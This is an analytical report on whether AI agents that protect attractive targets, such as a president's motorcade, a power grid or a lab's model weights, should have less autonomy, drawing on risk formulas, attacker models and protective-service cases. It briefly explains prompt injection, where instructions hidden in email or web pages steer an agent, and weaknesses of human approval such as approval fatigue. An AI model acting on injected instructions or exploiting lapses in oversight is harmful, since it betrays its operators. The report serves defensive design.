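# Should AI systems that guard attractive targets be given less autonomy?

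## What it means to tie human control to the likelihood of attack

AI agents are software systems, built around one or more AI models, that can take actions such as sending messages, changing files, granting access and operating equipment. Anyone who deploys one has to decide how much it may do on its own. Most guidance bases this decision on how much harm a wrong action could do. Under a different rule, the more an adversary stands to gain from attacking what an AI system protects or controls, the less the system should do without a human decision.

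The reasoning behind the rule is that whoever manages to steer an agent gains its powers, and that people try harder to do so when the prize is bigger. Requiring a human to approve the agent's actions first puts one more obstacle in an attacker's way. But that human may be tired, deceived or bribed, so the rule could fail where it requires the most human control.

A service that protects a head of state might use an AI system to sort incoming mail, check visitors against a watch list and suggest motorcade routes. Most of this is clerical work, and hardly anyone would bother to interfere with it if it were done for an ordinary person. But an assassin or a foreign intelligence service would greatly value knowing a president's route a day early. Under the rule, the system could still sort mail and suggest routes, but officers would make the decisions.

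An AI system that protects a power grid may have to disconnect a failing line faster than anyone can read an alert, before the fault spreads, so each added human decision reduces safety. The likely attackers want to disrupt the grid, and might be a hostile state, during or before a war, or a criminal group seeking a ransom.

An AI laboratory's model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, are worth stealing because whoever copies them has the model. The laboratory keeps its own copy, so it may not notice a theft, and nobody can reverse one. Suppose an AI agent looks after the servers that hold the weights and can grant access and move files. One wrong transfer could give a rival or a foreign state years of expensive work, which is why the research institute RAND grades defences for weights by the kind of attacker they should withstand.

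### Threat, attractiveness and incentive

Security analysts split the danger of a deliberate attack into threat, vulnerability and consequence. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) measures threat as the likelihood that an adversary attempts an attack, which depends on both intent and capability. The proposed rule concerns this likelihood. Vulnerability is the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. Consequence is the effect, which analysts commonly measure in lives, money, lost function and psychological damage. In the lexicon's worked example, the threat is 5 per cent. Guards fail to stop an attempted attack one time in ten, and security equipment then fails three times in ten, so the vulnerability is 3 per cent. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.15 per cent, which a standard risk formula would then combine with the consequence.

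DHS also distinguishes threats, which are directed at a target, from hazards such as storms, which are not. People can look for the worst-defended substation, and they adapt to defenses, which DHS calls threat shifting. Faced with a new barrier, adversaries may wait, spend more, change their method or pick a less protected target. Sometimes the new attack is more likely to succeed or does more harm than the one they gave up. A rule that sets human control according to adversaries' motives can therefore change those motives.

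When attacks are rare, analysts can't estimate the threat from past attacks, so they look for a proxy, such as target attractiveness. The oil-drilling trade association IADC, in its lexicon entry *Attractiveness*, defines it as an "estimate of the value of a target to a threat," a definition taken from an industry security standard. The idea is already common in building and plant security. The American Petroleum Institute (API) lists attractiveness to adversaries as a factor in the need for more security, along with threat, vulnerability and consequences. For terrorism, the Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG) treats attractiveness as a primary consideration. It gives the example of an attacker who wants to strike the federal government and so prefers a large federal building to an office block with a few government tenants. The symbolism score in ISC's *FSL Determination Matrix* (2008), a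 US scheme for grading federal buildings, is also based partly on attractiveness.

Attractiveness overlaps with harm more than the definition suggests. The factors that IADC lists include mass casualties, property damage and economic disruption, which are consequences of an attack. Ease of access is closer to vulnerability. Only a few factors, such as media attention and nearby landmarks, concern what the attacker gains. Anyone who sets human control by a score like this is therefore, to a fair extent, setting it by the stakes.

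Adversary incentive is a target's attractiveness, meaning what an attacker expects to gain, minus the resources an attack would take and the risk to the attacker. A bank vault is attractive to thieves, but its defences leave few of them with an incentive to rob it. The difference matters because tying human control to incentive could create a loop in which strong defences lower the incentive, the lower incentive justifies more autonomy, and more autonomy might weaken the defences again. The rule as stated avoids this loop by considering only the expected gain, but it therefore requires tight control even over systems that are already very hard to attack.

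The word "target" also has two meanings. DHS defines it as something an adversary has chosen to attack, which is the sense in "target attractiveness". In writing about autonomous weapons, a target is what the weapon acts on. An air-defence battery involves both, since it protects a city, which is the enemy's target, and fires at incoming missiles, which are the battery's targets. Debates about human control over targeting mostly concern targets like the missiles, while the proposed rule concerns the city, and also the battery if an enemy would gain by taking it over.

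Prompt injection is a form of attack peculiar to AI systems. An attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act for the attacker. The attacker may have no access to anything valuable, but if the agent does and can use that access without asking for approval, one successful deception may be enough for the attack to succeed. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue more generally that the possible points of attack multiply as autonomy rises, and they single out agents that store their users' passwords and keys.

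### Forms of human control

The most familiar form of human control is approval, in which the system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. Engineers call that person "in the loop". Under supervision with a veto, the system acts while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. Much depends on whether the system treats no response as consent. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a five-step scale for AI agents in financial institutions. On the first step, every action needs explicit approval, while on the second, actions go ahead after a timeout unless someone intervenes. An attacker therefore has to get an approver to agree, but only has to escape a supervisor's notice until the time runs out.

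Dual authorization requires two people to approve the same action. In security work it is mainly a defence against insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it by choice or under pressure, because corrupting one of them is not enough. The EU's AI Act uses it for another purpose. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's human-oversight provision as it stood in July 2026. For systems that identify people at a distance from features such as the face, it forbids users to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A rule based on the motive to attack would probably have made its exception elsewhere, because fugitives have more reason than most people to fool a camera.

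Under manual operation, a person carries out the action and the AI system at most advises.

Feng and colleagues sort such possibilities by the role left to the user. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before each step. The proposed rule depends on this separation because it would reduce autonomy without requiring a weaker model.

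| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck, needs credentials or wants sign-off on a consequential action |
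| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

Approval sits near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, at level 4 of 5, but at the very bottom of Narayanan and Nagaraj's, because the two scales describe different arrangements. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's, a person approves every action. In Feng and colleagues', the agent works alone and asks only at moments that someone marked in advance or that the agent itself recognises as important. Feng and colleagues admit that an agent may not recognise these moments reliably. So "a human approves" can describe a system with almost no autonomy or one with a great deal. A rule that requires a human in the loop therefore has to specify which actions need approval and that the approver must be human, since the "user" in Feng and colleagues' scheme can be another AI agent.

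A designer can also limit what a system does alone by removing a capability, such as its network connection or the tool that moves files, so that nobody has to decide whether to approve its use. This fixed restriction holds whatever the model or the person in charge believes at the time. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes guidance from OpenAI that some actions should be impossible for an agent and others should wait for a human to reauthorise them. It also describes OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. If the model itself decides which tasks to decline, that protection is not a fixed restriction, because it depends on the model's judgement,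 which a prompt injection tries to corrupt.

Feng and colleagues would object to calling a fixed restriction a cut in autonomy, because they use "agency" for what an agent is able to do and "autonomy" for how far it works without its user. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day unwatched. The proposed rule needs to define autonomy more broadly, as how much a system may do without a human decision, so that taking away tools does reduce it.

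The distinction matters because blocking a function and requiring human approval fail in different ways. Bengio and colleagues report that both Perplexity and Anthropic name approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing to requests without reading them, as a core weakness of human approval. Blocking a function avoids this problem because no one has to review requests. Some products offer likely targets a lockdown mode that blocks functions. Good results from this kind of blocking would support less autonomy, but they would not show that adding a human reviewer helps.

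### Stakes and motive

Under Article 14, oversight of a high-risk AI system must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance on its output, override it and stop it safely. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is the closest the article comes to mentioning an attacker.

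The EU AI Act could, at a stretch, be read as tying human control to the likelihood of attack, but its wording doesn't require that reading. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe, and a likely attack makes harm more probable. "Context of use" could include the enemies of the person whom a system serves. The European Commission's *Article 15* deals with attackers directly, but it imposes a technical duty. High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, with security measures suited to the circumstances and the risks. A provider that expects more attacks therefore has to harden the system, but the article doesn't oblige it to add human decisions.

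Regulators and scholars describe the Act in the same terms. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, summarises it in *Risk levels* as "the higher the risk posed by an AI application, the stricter the regulation". Risk here means the danger the system poses to others. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for matching human oversight to the severity and uncertainty of risks. The oversight duties are not yet in force. An amending law has moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For the uses listed in Annex III, the date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

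The Singapore Consensus has no legal force, but it is a good guide to what specialists currently recommend. It came out of a conference in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents calls for human decisions at defined points, "calibrated to the risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action". Whether an action is reversible doesn't depend on whether an attacker would want it done. Sensitivity is more closely related to an attacker's motive, since information is often sensitive because somebody wants it. The report also cites a Singapore government framework with four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. Unusual behaviour might reveal an attack already under way. Only the user's limits could reflect the chance of an attack beforehand, and only if the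 user thinks to account for it. Resistance to attackers has a separate heading, as it does in the EU Act.

Bengio and colleagues add that agents can be given more autonomy, with looser approval requirements, as they prove reliable. This is sensible for accidents, because a year without errors is some evidence about the next year. It is much weaker evidence about how an agent will perform against an attacker, since the agent may not have been attacked that year.

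The autonomy scales also emphasize stakes. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work and level 4 for work with many lower-stakes decisions. Narayanan and Nagaraj mention attackers in a score for the greatest harm that an incorrect or "adversarially-induced" output could cause, but the score measures only the size of that harm, not how likely anyone is to induce it.

The two approaches can lead to opposite results, as with an AI system that runs the ventilation of a remote mine and one that issues refunds for an online shop. A ventilation failure could kill a whole shift, but almost no outsider would profit from causing it. A wrong refund costs the shop twenty euros, which it may recover, but thousands of strangers would like one. Under guidance based on stakes, a person controls the ventilation and the refunds run automatically. A rule based purely on motive does the reverse,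 which is plainly wrong for the mine because fans can fail and models can make mistakes without an attacker.

Likelihood of attack is hard to defend as a replacement for stakes in deciding how much human control a system needs. It is more plausible as an additional factor, so that if two systems could do equal harm, the one more people want to attack should do less on its own. This version is also harder to test. A president's safety, a national grid and the weights of a leading AI model all combine the potential for grave harm with strong motives for attack, so strict human control over any of them would fit a rule based on stakes alone or on both factors. A better test would compare systems with similar stakes but different likelihoods of attack, such as the same grid software in a country at war and in one at peace, or the route planners for a motorcade and a school bus.

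## What risk formulas and models of attackers imply

The usual way to combine threat, vulnerability and consequence is to multiply them. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US disaster agency, gives the formula as:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone attacks a facility this year, a 20 per cent chance that the attack succeeds, and a loss of €50 million if it does. The risk is then €1 million a year. Because the factors multiply, a defender can halve the risk by halving any one of them.

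Engineers developed this kind of calculation for accidents and natural disasters. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces it to nineteenth-century flood forecasting on the Thames. For a flood, threat is how often the river reaches a given level, vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that level, and consequence is the damage the flood then does. The council, which advises the US government on science, found the department's models of natural hazards close to the state of the art. Analysts can build such models from long records and check them against real floods. Attacks on most facilities are too rare for that, so analysts use attractiveness as a stand-in for threat.

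### Scoring attractiveness

The American Petroleum Institute's *Security Vulnerability Assessment Methodology for the Petroleum and Petrochemical Industries* (2003) adapts a method for chemical plants. A team of staff scores each asset's attractiveness to each type of adversary, from 1 (no interest) to 5 (a very high degree of interest). The team considers much the same factors as those in IADC's list. Most facilities have only vague information about threats, so the institute suggests assuming that international terrorism is possible at any site that is attractive enough.

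An asset that is both critical and attractive counts as a target and can receive specific protection beyond site-wide measures. The proposed rule for AI systems has the same structure, but the added protection is human decisions rather than fences and guards.

The attractiveness score already includes some of the consequences, as the institute acknowledges, so multiplying it by a separate consequence score counts some of the harm twice.

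Argenti and Landucci (2016), in *Advanced Attractiveness Assessment of Process Facilities with respect to Malevolent External Attacks*, keep harm and motive further apart. They first score the harm that an attack on a plant could do to people nearby. They then multiply this by a local factor between 1 and 2, which reflects ten features such as political instability and armed groups in the area. Earlier attacks on similar plants carry the most weight. They tried the method on four plants:

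| Plant | Hazard score | Local factor | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum tank farm, Italy | 4 | 1.07 | 4.28 (low) |
| Petroleum depot, Libya | 5 | 1.82 | 9.10 (high) |
| Offshore gas terminal, Italy | 6 | 1.29 | 7.75 (medium) |
| Onshore gas terminal, UK | 7 | 1.07 | 7.48 (medium) |

The Libyan depot has a lower hazard score than either gas terminal but ranks as the most attractive target. In cases like this, a rule based on both motive and stakes gives a different result from one based only on stakes. There is little evidence that the new ranking is better, though. Argenti and Landucci compare their scores with those from an earlier version of their method, but don't test either version against a record of attacks. They also say their weighting reduces the arbitrariness of expert judgement without removing it.

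### The argument for the rule

Suppose that autonomy makes an AI system more vulnerable and that human approval lowers the vulnerability again. The formula then gives the value of approval:

Benefit of human control = Threat × Consequence × Reduction in vulnerability

If approval cuts an attacker's chance of success from 20 to 10 per cent, it saves €500,000 a year at the facility described above. At a facility with the same stakes but five times the threat, it saves €2.5 million. If approval costs €1 million a year in staff and delays, it is worth having at the second facility but not the first. So two systems that could do equal harm can warrant different amounts of human control.

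*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, by Rios and Rios Insua, gives an example with the same trade-off, in which the US government decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights. Marshals cut a hijacker's chance of success from 80 to 10 per cent. They are also a burden, so a flight that nobody attacks scores 80 out of 100 with marshals and 100 without. If somebody attacks, marshals raise the expected score from 28 to 72. On these invented figures, marshals are worthwhile only if the chance of an attempted hijacking is above about 31 per cent.

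For this argument to support the rule, several things have to be true:

- Human control lowers vulnerability, even against the attackers whom the most attractive targets draw.
- Adding control doesn't send attackers to something worse.
- The control doesn't itself increase the harm, as a delay on a power grid might.
- The cost of control rises more slowly than threat times consequence.
- Somebody can estimate the threat well enough to rank targets by it.

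The formula supports none of these assumptions, because each is a claim about attackers, reviewers or the system. The first may be the weakest, since a foreign intelligence service that wants a president's route can put far more effort into deceiving or bribing the approver than a petty criminal could. If a target is ten times as likely to be attacked as another, but human approval reduces its vulnerability by only a tenth as much, the extra threat adds nothing to the value of approval.

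### Where the formula goes wrong

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula's scores can't show how best to divide a security budget and that it ignores correlations among its factors. Threat depends on vulnerability if attackers look for weak targets, and on consequence if they want to do harm. The National Research Council agreed that the three factors are a sensible way to break risk into parts, but concluded that multiplying them is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because each factor can affect the others.

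*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses an example to show how badly risk figures can mislead a defender. The defender has records of two kinds of attack, A and B, and can strengthen defences against only one. Attack A has succeeded 46 per cent of the time and attack B only 11 per cent, so A looks like the greater danger. The attackers know, but the defender doesn't, that elite teams carried out some of the attacks and ordinary teams carried out the rest.

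| Attackers | Attack A: successes / attempts | Attack B: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 10 / 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 / 100 (5%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 / 1,100 (46%) | 110 / 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with attack B as with attack A. Attack A has the better overall record only because the elite teams nearly always chose it. If the defender strengthens defences against A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. An organisation that used past incidents to decide which of its AI agents need human approval could make the same mistake if skilled attackers had so far concentrated on one agent.

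Brown and Cox also show that a ranking of threats can become wrong once an attacker learns it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks. An attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two because they are probably well defended and the bottom two because they are unlikely to work, and choose the middle one. An unsure attacker might instead trust the experts and choose the attack they rate most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then prove just as accurate, because the attacker would follow it too.

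According to the National Research Council, FEMA responded to doubts about threat estimates by cutting the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some of its security grant programmes, so that priorities would depend less on assumptions about attackers. The proposed rule does the opposite by giving more weight to threat, the factor that analysts know least about.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defend the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They regard expected loss as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and argue that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or a storm. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the critics' methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful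 and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

Brown and Cox are right about the counterexample, but its figures are invented, so it can't show how often the formula misleads people in practice. They also cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the claim that expert forecasts in this area do slightly worse than random guesses. That research was about predicting what nations, combatants and political leaders would do, which is much harder than judging that a president is a more attractive target than a school bus driver.

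Ezell and colleagues' defence still supports only the fairly modest claim that the formula can describe the risk at one moment, given a decent estimate of the threat. But the proposed rule requires a prediction of how the risk will change when somebody adds or removes human control, which could also change the threat. A single attractiveness score can't provide that prediction.

### Planning for an attacker who reacts

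Cox recommends models in which the defender plans for the attacker's best response. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The defender lists the possible ways to spend a limited budget.
2. For each one, the defender works out which target an attacker who had seen the defences would choose.
3. The defender picks the option under which the attacker's best choice does the least damage.

Another example from Brown and Cox provides figures to illustrate this. An attacker can carry out one of two plans, perhaps against two port cities. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has 60 per cent. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 in either. If the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible, the expected deaths are as follows:

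| Defence | If the attacker chooses A | If the attacker chooses B | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 30,000 | 600,000 | B |
| Protect B heavily | 300,000 | 60,000 | A |
| Protect both lightly | 60,000 | 120,000 | B |

Without any defences, plan B is more dangerous than plan A, so a defender who simply ranked the plans by danger would spend the whole budget on stopping B. The attacker would then switch to A, and the expected deaths would be 300,000. Lightly protecting both cities would limit expected deaths to 120,000.

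In some models, the defender also responds after the attack. Parnell, Smith and Moxley use this approach in a bioterrorism model, which they demonstrate with made-up data. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* reports their argument that standard methods may fail to capture an intelligent attacker's intent. A committee that reviewed DHS's first bioterrorism assessment, completed in 2006, had already criticised it for not treating terrorists as intelligent adversaries, according to Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. By 2008, officers and staff at the US Naval Postgraduate School had used models of reacting attackers in more than a hundred infrastructure studies, the National Academies reported, and some of this work led to a tool for analysing the weaknesses of power grids.

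McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, model in more detail what the attacker wants. In their model, an attack's value to the attacker is the chance of success times the gain, minus the chance of failure times the loss from failing, minus the cost of attacking, all as the attacker perceives them. This value is close to what this report calls adversary incentive. Attackers spread their attacks over the available targets and methods in proportion to this value, and they ignore targets they don't know about.

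McGill and colleagues tried the model on an imaginary chemical store with an annual risk of $18,899 from one type of attack. Better access control inside the site raised the risk slightly, to $19,003, and better detection at the outer edge raised it to $19,248. Both measures mainly hindered the less destructive attacks, so attackers turned to more destructive ones. Vehicle barriers worked against the most destructive attack and cut the risk to $2,935.

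The two increases are small, about half a per cent and 2 per cent, and the model makes displacement hard to avoid because it holds the total number of attacks across all targets constant, so no attacker ever gives up. McGill and colleagues say that in reality this number changes too. Still, the example shows that a measure can work as intended against one kind of attack and leave the defender no safer.

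Their model also poses a problem for the proposed rule, because an attacker's motive sometimes adds no information to vulnerability and consequence. This happens when attackers want only to do as much damage as possible, know as much as the defender, don't expect to survive and have negligible costs. The value of an attack to them is then vulnerability times consequence. A hostile state that wants a blackout may be fairly close to this, so a rule based on stakes and vulnerability would already cover most of the grid case.

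Considering motive separately is more useful for model weights, because a thief's gain can be much larger or smaller than the laboratory's loss. A rival years behind would gain a great deal from a copy, while one with an equally good model would gain little.

The correlation between vulnerability and threat can also strengthen the case for human control. If requiring human approval makes an AI agent harder to exploit, fewer people may try, which reduces the risk further. The basic formula leaves out this further reduction because it holds the threat constant. It also leaves out any harm that the deterred attackers do elsewhere.

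All these models depend on what the defender assumes about the attacker. Much of game theory assumes that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic in counterterrorism, where both sides hide them. In their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, the defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want and believe, then works out how often each attack would seem best to such an attacker. In the marshals example, the government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it faces one class of terrorist and a 20 per cent chance of another. The government could compare the resulting estimate of the threat with the 31 per cent at which marshals become worthwhile, though the estimate would be unreliable if its guesses about the attacker were wrong.

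### Control that attackers can see

In McGill and colleagues' model, attackers act on their perceived chance of success. Human control they know about can therefore deter them before it has stopped an attack, and even a fake camera may help. If nobody outside an organisation knows that its AI agent needs human approval, that requirement lowers vulnerability but doesn't discourage attempts.

Visible controls can also show attackers where the valuable things are. Brown and Cox give the example of an attacker who assumes that defenders protect most heavily what they value most. This hardly matters for a president, who is already a known target. But a laboratory that requires human approval for file transfers on only a few servers may reveal which ones hold the weights. It could avoid this by applying the same rule to many servers, though people would then have to approve more transfers.

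In Brown and Cox's example of the two port cities, an attacker who can't investigate either plan always tries B and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. One who can find out in advance whether each plan will work attacks only 72 per cent of the time but always succeeds. This supports their suggestion that better-informed attackers give up on attacks they can see will fail, but not that this makes them less of a threat, since more attacks succeed overall. So it may help to let attackers know that human approval exists and is strict, but it would be dangerous to let them learn when the approvers are tired or which requests they approve with little scrutiny.

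### Displacement to softer targets

If attackers can switch targets, extra human control at the most attractive target helps only until they prefer the second-best one. After that, more control at the first adds work without making anybody safer. How much control a system needs therefore depends on what else the attacker could go after, which the system's own attractiveness score doesn't measure.

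An attacker's alternatives differ among the three running cases. An assassin fixed on one president would not switch to another victim, but could try another way to learn the motorcade's route, such as bribing a driver. Tightly controlling the AI system that plans the motorcade would then achieve little unless the officers around it were equally well protected.

Brown and Cox argue that people assessing risk to a power grid should ask whether an attack on a substation could lead to a blackout like the one in the north-eastern United States in 2003, rather than assess the substation on its own. An operator could require human approval for the actions of AI systems at its most prominent sites and still have a large blackout because a failure at a minor site spreads.

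If a laboratory protects its weights well, thieves may target a competitor instead. The laboratory benefits, but the public gains nothing if the competitor's model is just as capable and dangerous. Companies that each apply a rule only to themselves will therefore tend to overestimate the benefit of control. A common standard for all laboratories with similar models would avoid this problem.

### The cost of guarding everything

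Defenders who are uncertain about attackers can spread protection more widely. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that does best in the worst case, across all threat estimates consistent with what the defender knows. They use the two port cities to show why. In their version, the attacker cares only about success and can find out beforehand whether plan B will work, but can't investigate A. There is a 60 per cent chance that B will work, and if it won't, the attacker tries A. Protecting only the city that B threatens saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both lightly saves 576,000.

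This result depends on light protection being nearly as good as heavy protection. If light protection limited deaths in either city to 300,000 instead of 200,000, protecting both would save only 504,000 lives, and concentrating on B would be better.

Approval fatigue is likely to get worse when reviewers have to approve more actions. A laboratory with ten good reviewers may be safer if they check only transfers from the servers that hold the weights, rather than every action by every agent. The American Petroleum Institute combines the two approaches, with basic protection for the whole site and extra measures for likely targets.

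Fixed restrictions suit the basic level better because they need no reviewers, though they can still seriously hamper people who need the blocked functions. Brown and Cox would also spend more on resilience, the ability to keep working or recover quickly after an attack, which helps no matter which target the attacker chooses. A grid operator can install spare equipment and practise restoring power, but a laboratory can't make stolen weights secret again, so it has to rely much more on preventing the theft.

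## How protective services decide who gets more protection

If a rule depends on how attractive a target is, somebody has to judge that. Protective services have long made this judgement about people, because they have too few trained officers to guard everyone equally. They base protection on office or on assessed threat. Under the first, the holder of a post gets a set level of protection, regardless of what is known about current threats. Under the second, officials estimate the danger to a person or at an event, then decide what to provide.

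The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, has examined how the Secret Service applies both. GAO's *Secret Service* (2025) covers the shooting of Donald Trump at a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024. GAO's *Secret Service* (2026) covers the Secret Service's protection policies from fiscal year 2015 to 2025.

### Office and assessed threat

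A sitting US president automatically gets extra protective assets, meaning specialist teams and equipment. For most other people, officials have more to decide:

| Person | Why they get protection | How much they get |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting president | Office | Extra assets automatically |
| Former president | Former office, for life unless they decline | Similar basic staffing for each, which the head of the protective team can adjust to the visit |
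| Major presidential candidate, before the Butler shooting | Candidacy, once the Secretary of Homeland Security designates them | A standard team, plus extra assets case by case |
| Visiting head of state | Office | Depends on an assigned threat level, the type of visit and how public it is |
| Federal judge (US Marshals Service) | A risk or threat assessment | Depends partly on available resources |

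Several of these arrangements consider both the person's office and the threat to them. A foreign president gets Secret Service protection in the United States because of the office, but the size of that protection depends partly on the threat level, which the agency reassesses every year or before each visit. A US president can also order protection for an official, such as the White House press secretary.

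Office is as much a proxy for stakes as for attractiveness, so a tier that depends on it can't show whether motive matters separately.

The treatment of former presidents comes closer to testing the proposed rule. Barack Obama, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush got the same basic staffing for trips within the United States. Trump had the same legal status but got more even before the Butler shooting, and the Secret Service told GAO that this was because of his elevated profile and the specific threats against him. This resembles the version of the rule that considers attackers' motives as well as the stakes. But Trump was also running for president, which complicates the comparison because his death would have had larger political consequences.

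After the shooting, Congress moved towards protecting candidates based on their position. According to GAO, the Enhanced Presidential Security Act of 2024 gives major candidates the same standards for assigning agents that previously covered only the president and vice-president. A fixed level of protection like this is wasteful because it also covers candidates whom few people want to attack, but it still works when a warning never reaches the official who has to decide.

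### RAVEC and the Duke of Sussex

In Britain, the Executive Committee for the Protection of Royalty and Public Figures (RAVEC) decides who gets police protection. It has an independent chair and members from the Home Office, the Metropolitan Police, the Royal Household, the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office. Lane (2024) says in *Duke of Sussex v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* that RAVEC deals with people at particular risk from terrorism, extremism and "fixated behaviour", which usually means an obsession with a public figure.

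Under RAVEC's 2017 policy, a Risk Management Board analyses the risk to a person, and RAVEC evaluates the analysis before deciding on protection. The board gives levels for threat, vulnerability and impact, which are essentially the three factors in the standard risk formula, with "impact" in place of "consequence".

RAVEC skipped this analysis for Prince Harry, the Duke of Sussex, who announced in January 2020 that he would step back from official duties and then moved abroad. The terms he reached with the royal family gave several reasons his household would still need security after he stopped official work: his birth, his military service, his wife's public profile and a history of targeting by right-wing extremists. At a Buckingham Palace meeting on 27 January, officials agreed that the Home Office would complete a risk assessment. RAVEC's chair, Sir Richard Mottram, obtained three threat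 assessments in February but didn't commission an analysis from the Risk Management Board. On 28 February he wrote that the existing police protection would end by 31 March. RAVEC would consider security for future visits case by case.

The Duke sued. Luo (2025), in *Security, the Sussexes and Sir Geoffrey’s Judgments*, sets out the legal principle at issue, which is that a public authority has to follow its own policy unless it has a good reason not to. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2024, and the Duke lost again in the Court of Appeal's *Duke of Sussex v. The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). The appeal judges agreed with him that Mottram had failed to follow the policy, but found that he had good reason:

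- The policy was internal, unpublished and about a field in which RAVEC and the police had special expertise.
- The courts should respect RAVEC's judgement on so politically sensitive a matter.
- Documents from the time explained why the board wouldn't do further analyses.
- The Duke was now moving in and out of the group that RAVEC protects, so it was sensible to make separate arrangements for each visit.

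The Duke's lawyers had argued that he faced the same risks as before and that an attack on him would have as great an impact. The Court of Appeal accepted that a new analysis would very likely have led the board to confirm the earlier levels of threat, vulnerability and impact. But the analysis would not have dealt with uncertain future visits or with the government's appetite for risk, which the court considered critical.

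Officials can agree that a threat is unchanged and still lawfully reduce protection. Similarly, scoring AI systems by how attractive they are as targets would show which ones should have more human control under the proposed rule, but somebody would still have to decide how much is enough. Two laboratories might agree about how badly a foreign state wants their model weights and still disagree about how much delay they will accept to protect them.

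The ruling is weak evidence that the decision was safe, because the judges asked only whether it was lawful. It is more useful as a model for exceptions. An operator could have to record its reason before giving an AI agent more autonomy than its score allows, and a reviewer could later check whether the reason was good.

The Duke's family returned to Britain in August 2026. That December, after a new risk assessment, RAVEC refused him police protection and called his current arrangements "proportionate", according to Newsday's *Prince Harry loses latest bid for UK taxpayer-funded security* (2026), which cites the *Daily Telegraph*. RAVEC will now review the arrangements every year, according to Backus and Royston's *Prince Harry faces difficult choice after UK police protection blow* (2026). They add that the Duke wants his protection to depend on the threat against him rather than his former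 role. The government doesn't disclose details of such arrangements, so outsiders can't tell whether RAVEC found a lower threat or accepted a higher risk.

### Attackers who gave no warning

Explicit threats are a poor guide for officials who assess the danger to public figures. In the 1990s the psychologist Robert Fein and the Secret Service agent Bryan Vossekuil led the agency's Exceptional Case Study Project, which covered 83 people who had attacked a prominent public figure in the United States, or come close to doing so, between 1949 and 1996. They studied the records of each case and interviewed some of the people involved. Fewer than one in ten had made a direct threat to the target or to the police. Many more had told someone else about their plans or written about them.

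A service that increased protection only after an explicit threat would therefore have acted too late in most of these cases. This supports basing the proposed rule on how attractive a target is, which anyone can estimate before a particular attacker appears.

Fein and Vossekuil also found that many attackers had considered more than one target. They chose according to what they wanted, such as fame or revenge, and whom they could reach. Arthur Bremer, who shot the presidential candidate George Wallace in 1972, had first set out to kill President Richard Nixon. An attacker who mainly wants fame can switch between public figures quite easily, so tighter protection for a president may put a governor or a film star in more danger.

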